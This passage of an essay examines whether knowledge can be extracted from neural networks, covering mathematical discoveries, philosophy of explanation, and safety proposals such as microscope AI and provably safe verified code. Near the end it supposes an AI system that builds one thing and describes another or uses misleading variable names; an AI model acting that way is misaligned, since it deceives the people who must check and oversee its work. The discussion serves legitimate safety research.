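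These patterns led them to an algorithm they called the scaffolding map. It starts at the highest peaks and works outwards and downwards from every peak, one height at a time, copying the steps it meets from right to left. For example, in the path 110100, where 1 is a step up and 0 a step down, the six steps end at heights 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0.

| Height | Positions copied | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
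| 2 | 4, 2 | 1 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

The output is 110010. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) prove in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the algorithm agrees with the zeta map for all paths of any length, apart from a convention about which way to read the result.

The discovery is modest, since the zeta map was already known and an older algorithm, the sweep map, also goes through a path height by height. But the case is useful because an inexact description of the network led to an exact theorem about paths. The algorithm copies steps up as well as steps down, while the network mostly ignores steps up. A simple probe could read the heights from the network's activations with only 84% accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe the network as running a "fuzzy" version of their algorithm. A description with those flaws would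 do badly as a compact proof about the network.

A more accurate network doesn't always reveal more when examined. In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained networks that correctly predicted the rank of new curves more than 98% of the time. Early in training, the importance of each prime followed a murmuration-like wave. Later it mostly declined steadily as the primes got larger, much as in the Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists have long used to estimate ranks. Someone who examined only the finished networks might well have rediscovered these sums and missed the wave.

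### When the answer comes first

Some of the best-known AI results of 2026, by contrast, are proofs or counterexamples that models wrote out as their answers. Nobody had to examine the models' weights or activations to get them, so they are not extracted statements. The models are also not transparent.

The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture said that the map can then be undone as a whole, so two different points never land in the same place.

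On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that breaks this rule, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Baez (2026) gives it as

F(x, y, z) = ( y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points land on (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies it with a proof-checking program. The entry is dated the day of the announcement. The conjecture is false regardless of how the model found the map.

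People had to understand the knot relation before they could prove it, but they knew the Jacobian counterexample worked before they understood it. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* on the blog What's new, noting that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians who have checked the example therefore still have plenty to explain, including where the formula comes from and whether similar ones exist.

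The map has a simple symmetry. If x is multiplied by any non-zero number t, y is divided by t, and z is divided by t², then the three outputs are divided by t², divided by t, and multiplied by t. Setting t = −1 flips the signs of x, y, and the last two outputs. The second and third points in the list differ only in the signs of x and y, and their last two outputs are zero, so if one of them maps to (−1/4, 0, 0), the other must too. Other values of t give infinitely many more collisions. The symmetry also implies that the determinant can depend only on xy and x²z, but it doesn't explain the more surprising fact that the determinant is constant.

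## Can extracted statements stand as knowledge without the model?

The proof of the knot theorem never refers to the knot network, so people can accept the theorem without relying on the network. Philosophers disagree about how far this independence extends to the rest of science.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish between how people arrive at an idea and what justifies believing it. The chemist August Kekulé reportedly thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of experiments. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that scientists can likewise use a neural network to decide which hypothesis to pursue, then justify that hypothesis in other ways. The network's opacity is a problem if they instead treat its outputs as findings.

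Besides the knot theorem, Duede discusses earthquake aftershocks. The best theory of where they occur scored only 0.583 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, where 0.5 is chance. Phoebe DeVries and colleagues divided the Earth's crust into blocks and trained a network to predict which ones would have an aftershock within a year of a large earthquake. The network scored 0.85. They compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. These quantities were neither inputs nor outputs of the network. Duede argues that it doesn't matter whether the network represents them, because the revised theory is what needs support.

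In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a logistic regression with two fitted numbers, based on the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. The network's accuracy was therefore poor evidence for any particular theory of stress. But they could show this without examining the network's internals, which supports Duede's general point.

Someone might object that measuring which inputs mattered to the knot network was a way of interpreting it. Duede replies that people can read the inputs anyway, and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This reply doesn't apply to the zeta map, where researchers did look inside a transformer, but the proof there doesn't depend on what they saw.

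Duede's argument is sound for statements that can get independent support. The statements don't have to be short or summarise the model. Conjectures about knots can be proved, and crystal structures supported the claim about the antibiotic's target. A claim that Claude suspects it is being tested has no comparable source of support, because it is about Claude's own activations. Sometimes the output itself is the finding, as Duede says of predicted protein structures. Until someone measures a particular structure, the main reason to believe the prediction is the model's record on other proteins.

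### Knowing that and knowing why

Independent support can also establish something that nobody understands. Mathematicians argued about this after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border get different colours. In outline, the proof works like this:

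1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. Show that this map must contain at least one of 1,936 listed arrangements of countries (Appel and Haken later shortened the list to 1,476).
3. Show that if a map containing any of these arrangements needs five colours, then so does some smaller map.
4. This contradicts step 1, so no map needs five colours.

A computer checked the cases in step 3, which would have been far too much work by hand. Appel and Haken wrote that the result dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the developments leading up to it.

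In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, so he concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly on experimental grounds, and that accepting it meant changing the concept of proof. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that traditional proofs also depend on trusting whoever did the calculations. Secco and Pereira (2017) apply Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments to the dispute and conclude that some of the alleged problems disappear.

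Teller's reply seems right about whether the theorem is true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier also produced a version of the proof in which a proof-checking program verifies every step. But neither explains why four colours are enough. Someone who checks every case learns that each one works, but may find no common reason. The mathematician Robin Thomas helped find a simpler proof in the 1990s, which still needs a computer, but his *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* describes the theorem as "not yet fully understood".

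If knowledge requires only truth and good grounds for belief, the four-colour theorem is knowledge. A 40-page formula that kept correctly predicting which apples would spoil would also be a strong candidate, but many scientists want more than truth and good grounds.

### Designs that nobody can explain

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment. They write that as scientists they would not be satisfied with it, because they would also want to understand how it made its predictions.

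The physicist Mario Krenn has used computer programs to find experimental designs that are hard to understand. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, this began when Krenn was a student and nobody in the research group could find a suitable setup for a quantum experiment. Krenn spent a few hours writing a program to search for one, left it running overnight and found a proposed solution the next day. Understanding such solutions usually takes weeks, and sometimes people fail. With Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, Krenn also used AI to design gravitational wave detectors. The program found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing ones, which physicists can confirm by calculation, but after half a year of analysis Krenn's team still could not say why the designs work.

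These designs came from a search program rather than from inside a trained model, but an extracted formula could leave people with the same lack of understanding. Krenn and Champion use a definition of understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. For example, anyone who understands pendulums knows that a longer one swings more slowly. With the detectors, physicists have to calculate the effect of every change.

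Other physicists have different priorities. Malone's *AI's black box problem* quotes David Sutherland, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Admir Greljo says that people could check an autonomous AI scientist's results by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. These are good ways to decide whether to believe a result, and an observatory could reasonably build a detector that nobody can explain if the calculations are reliable. But Krenn's objection is about the purpose of physics. Wengenmayr makes a similar distinction in *Artificial Inspiration*, writing that a black box is harmless in some uses but undermines the goal of understanding a physical system.

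Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" because people learn from one another by talking, not by examining each other's neurons, and could learn from machines the same way. The teacher would draw diagrams, find new examples of an idea, answer questions and set exercises.

Krenn's group has already made some designs easier to learn from. Its 2021 program Theseus draws quantum experiments as graphs and removes every unnecessary part. The researchers immediately saw from one of its solutions how to produce a more complicated kind of entanglement. More recently, Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues had a language model write short programs that each generate a family of experiments, so that a reader can see what the designs have in common. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes the results as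 easy for researchers to understand.

A Teacher AI could give a clear lesson that is wrong, just as language models write plausible but false descriptions of activations. Exercises would help detect this if someone can check the answers independently. They would also show whether people do better after the lesson, which is Michie's standard.

### What a short statement leaves out

An extracted statement that people understand may still be too simple to replace the model. The eight rules extracted from the diabetes network made about four more mistakes per 100 patients than the network did. A language model also predicted text less well when formulas replaced some of its parts. If a hospital keeps the network because it is more accurate, it can use the rules only alongside the network. The rules may also mislead a doctor about patients for whom the network does something the rules omit.

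Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, give this supplementary role a philosophical basis. Constructive empiricism is Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims for theories that fit everything people can observe, and that someone can accept such a theory without believing that the unobservable things in it exist. Müller and colleagues treat an opaque classifier as the object of study and its inputs and outputs as the observations. They require a theory of the classifier to agree with every output recorded so far, predict new outputs well enough, and be revisable by an algorithm when a new output contradicts it. If several theories meet these conditions, users can choose the one most useful to them.

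Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds a theory out of rules such as "if age is between 50 and 64 and blood glucose is between 7 and 9, the network predicts diabetes" (an invented example). Each rule describes a box in the space of possible inputs:

1. Run the classifier on an input, and use a standard attribution method to pick the features that mattered most to the prediction.
2. Look for an existing box that uses those features and contains the input. If there is none, make a new one.
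3. If there is a box but its prediction is wrong, break it into separate boxes for the inputs it contained.
4. Merge nearby boxes that have the same prediction, unless the result would overlap another box.

To apply these boxes to a new patient, someone first has to run the classifier to find out which features affected the prediction for that patient. The boxes can therefore explain predictions the classifier has already made, but they cannot replace it, even though each one is easy to read. Users can limit how many features a box involves, but a complicated classifier may still need a very large number of boxes.

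A model is the right standard of accuracy for statements about the model itself, where any omission is a real loss, but not for statements about the world. The dark-matter formula was less accurate than its network on familiar halos but more accurate on denser ones. Scientific laws also simplify. The formula for a falling ball ignores air resistance, but physicists still regard it as knowledge because they know when it applies. When a short formula fits the existing data less well than a network does, the formula may be missing something important, or the network may be fitting noise. New data, preferably from different conditions, can help show which.

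### Choosing between explanations

A network may have many possible simplifications, so researchers need a way to choose among them. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, combines ideas from four philosophical accounts of explanation. To be valid, a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace causes step by step and make predictions that could fail. Researchers then compare valid explanations by their virtues, including accuracy, simplicity and success on data obtained after the explanation was written.

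One of the less familiar virtues is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation connects separate observations:

co-explanation = log( probability of all the observations together ÷ product of their separate probabilities )

Suppose an explanation gives each of two crates of apples a 50% chance of spoiling, but implies that they will either both spoil or both keep because the apples came from the same tree. If both spoil, the joint probability of that outcome is 50%, while the product of the separate probabilities is 25%. The ratio is 2, so the explanation scores one bit.

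Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation has it if every small change would lower

log(accuracy) − complexity

For example, adding "except on Fridays" to an explanation might improve the first term by three bits but add eight bits of complexity. The total gets worse, so the original explanation scores better than this variant. Surprise accounting uses a similar trade-off.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods neglect some of these virtues. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, without a general law that predicts which circuits a network will contain. Some features in a sparse autoencoder hardly affect the model's output, so researchers could change them without the explanation failing any test. Marchetti and colleagues' theory of how networks learn groups comes closer to providing general laws.

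Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the explanatory virtues, including simplicity, as signs that an explanation is true. In constructive empiricism, simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. The orbit network gives some reason for caution about simplicity, because researchers found no sign of Newton's law inside it, even though the law is simple and accounts for the orbits the network predicted. Requiring explanations to refer to real parts of the network would exclude Newton's law, but only after someone had looked for it there. Simplicity may therefore be a better sign of truth in theories of planets than in explanations of networks, since ordinary training selects mainly for accurate predictions.

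### Understanding through an opaque model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can gain understanding from a model without first extracting a theory from it. Sullivan begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of a neighbourhood, in which two kinds of counters occupy a board and each counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, even though being in a minority is not enough to make a counter move.

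Schelling's segregation model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, but not that it arose that way in any real city. To find out, researchers had to study what residents want, and years later they found limited support. This evidence is needed whether someone runs the simulation on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than opacity does.

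She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Future diseases, from medical records | Partial: the network seems to rely in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Weak: the network relies partly on grooming and on how people pose |

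The researchers who built the third network suggested that it supported a theory about hormones before birth. Given five photos each of a gay man and a straight man, the network distinguished them correctly 91% of the time. Sullivan points out that grooming habits aren't evidence about hormones in the womb, so this accuracy doesn't support the theory.

The comparison is a good argument that opacity isn't the only obstacle to understanding. The asthma rule is the reverse case, as it was fully readable but still misleading. Readable and opaque models both need evidence for the link.

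This evidence may not be enough. Before anyone trained the network, doctors knew that a mole's appearance mattered. If the network has found a new visual sign of cancer, its accuracy shows that the sign exists but doesn't identify it. Someone has to extract the sign before doctors can look for it themselves or study its cause. Sullivan does say that newly discovered patterns need further investigation. Critics reply that her argument works only for a weak kind of understanding that doesn't require explaining why something happens.

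The disagreement is partly about what kind of model a trained network is. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares it to a highly idealised toy model like Schelling's. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats it as a phenomenological model, one that describes a regularity without giving its underlying mechanism. Jensen's comparison seems closer for most of the networks here. Schelling's simulation can suggest a cause only because it has a mechanism that anyone can state in a sentence.

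### When there may be no short theory

Some networks may contain no short theory to extract. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. People have long tried to capture good Go play in instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think that Go needs an enormous number of rules, and that however many people write down, the remaining ones still matter.

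They expect the same of any system that knows a lot about the everyday world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No general principle implies these facts. Researchers have compressed networks that classify everyday photographs, but as of 2019 they could not readily shrink them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Printed at 500 to a page, those numbers would fill a 200-page book, and nobody could learn to recognise a dog by reading it.

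The instructions for making such a network are much shorter, since fewer than 100 lines of code can define one that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, people understand these networks best through their design, learning rule and training goal. The rest comes from the training data, which nobody can summarise.

This argument is convincing for everything a large model knows, taken as a whole. But one model may combine a million separate facts with some compact methods, and researchers can sometimes extract the methods, as they did for modular addition. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that short models can work where the world itself is simple, as with the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads. How far people can compress a network's knowledge therefore depends largely on its subject. They can reduce planetary motion to short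 laws, but not a collection of facts about balloons.

A training recipe is also a weak theory. It fails de Regt and Dieks's test because someone who knows the code and the data usually cannot predict how the trained network will answer a question without training and running it. Marchetti and colleagues got further with their simple networks by proving the order in which training builds up the parts of a solution, but nobody can yet do this for a network that recognises balloons.

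### Could people keep the knowledge and never deploy the model?

The question matters to AI safety researchers because, if a powerful model might be dangerous, people could try to extract the knowledge they need from it without ever letting it act. This is the idea behind microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger's overview of 11 safety proposals develops from Chris Olah's work. Before studying what the model has learned, people would use interpretability tools to check that it is not searching for ways to achieve a goal. Goodfire's Alzheimer's test is a small example of this kind of extraction, since the final regression runs without Pleiades.

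The most obvious objection is that people would lose most of what makes the model useful. Nobody can drive a car or translate a phone call by consulting notes about what a network knows. Hubinger thought competitiveness was perhaps the biggest doubt about the plan. The reply is that the strength of this objection depends on where the value of advanced AI comes from. If a few large decisions matter most, such as which drug to develop, people have time to read and think. If the value comes from doing millions of small tasks cheaply, a company that only studies its models will lose business to one that deploys them.

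The tools may also miss important knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording's argument implies that nobody could read everything in a large model. Defenders can answer that people need only the part that bears on their question, as with the Alzheimer's test, but this works less well for finding warnings about problems nobody has thought of. Olah also expects models much more capable than people to use increasingly unfamiliar concepts, so models may become harder to read as they contain more that people don't know. A Teacher AI might help explain those concepts, but people would have to trust its explanations.

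Even if the tools work well, keeping the model switched off doesn't make its knowledge safe. Krenn and Champion warn that an artificial scientist might accidentally discover a biological weapon that is easy to reproduce. Someone who read about such a weapon in a model's activations could build it without the model.

### Replacing a network with verified code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose extracting working software instead of knowledge for people to read. Their approach amounts to this:

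1. Train a network to do a task.
2. Have AI tools extract the algorithm and knowledge it has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code.
3. Have AI write a proof that the code meets a specification that people have chosen.
4. Check the proof with a simple, trusted program, and run only the code.

The plan relies on proofs being easy for a computer to check even when they are very hard to find. People need to understand the specification and trust the checker, but they don't have to understand the code or trust the AI that wrote it. Gonthier's computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem gives mathematicians the same sort of assurance. Accepting that assurance without an explanation is reasonable for safety, where knowing that a system will not do something can be more urgent than knowing why.

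The plan requires people to state what they want as a formal specification. They can do this for a program that sorts a list or controls access to a file, but nobody has a formal definition of "does not harm the patient". A proof about a physical system is also only as reliable as the equations that describe the system. Supporters can start by proving that a system meets narrow requirements, such as a limit on the dose a pump can deliver. This would be valuable, but it falls well short of proving that a general-purpose AI system is safe.

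Extracting the code is also difficult. MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop, works only on small networks that perform simple tasks, and nobody has extracted comparable code for recognising a balloon. Researchers could put the general method into code and leave the facts in a large table, much as Lillicrap and Kording separate principles from data. A computer could then verify how the code uses the table, but not whether the table describes balloons correctly. Another option is to keep the network for recognition and use verified code to limit what the system can do with the result. This would not replace the network, but it may be the most practical version of the plan.

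Both microscope AI and verified code would also take more work than running the trained network. The usual reply is that extraction only has to be done once, the result can be used many times, and AI systems could do most of it. But the amount of work needed for a large model is unknown, since several researchers failed to explain a 432-weight network well enough to estimate its accuracy.

### Building things that come with an account

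Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) suggests a way to avoid extraction. Flint contrasts search and design as ways of making things. In search, people set a criterion and a computer tries candidates until one meets it. Neural networks are trained this way, and they come with no account of how they work. In design, people assemble parts they understand and produce an account along with the object. A bridge, for example, comes with drawings and calculations that other engineers can use to check it, repair it or build a longer one.

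Interpretability researchers try to explain what a search has found after it has finished. Flint would rather automate design, so that an AI system produces both an object and an explanation of it that people can follow. Posner and colleagues make a related proposal for science, arguing that training has to favour reusable mechanisms from the start.

Models built from understandable parts would probably perform worse. Search has succeeded at tasks such as recognising faces, for which people never designed a good solution by hand. Automated designers might do better than people did, because they can test far more combinations of understandable parts. Castro and colleagues' search for programs did this successfully on a small scale. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right about balloons, some tasks need too much detail for any designer to fit into a short account.

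An explanation supplied with an object can also be false. An AI system might build one thing and describe another, or give a variable a misleading name. Someone would still have to check the explanation, but the designer could make this easier by choosing parts that people can test separately. The parts of a trained network are harder to test alone than a beam, which engineers can load until it bends.
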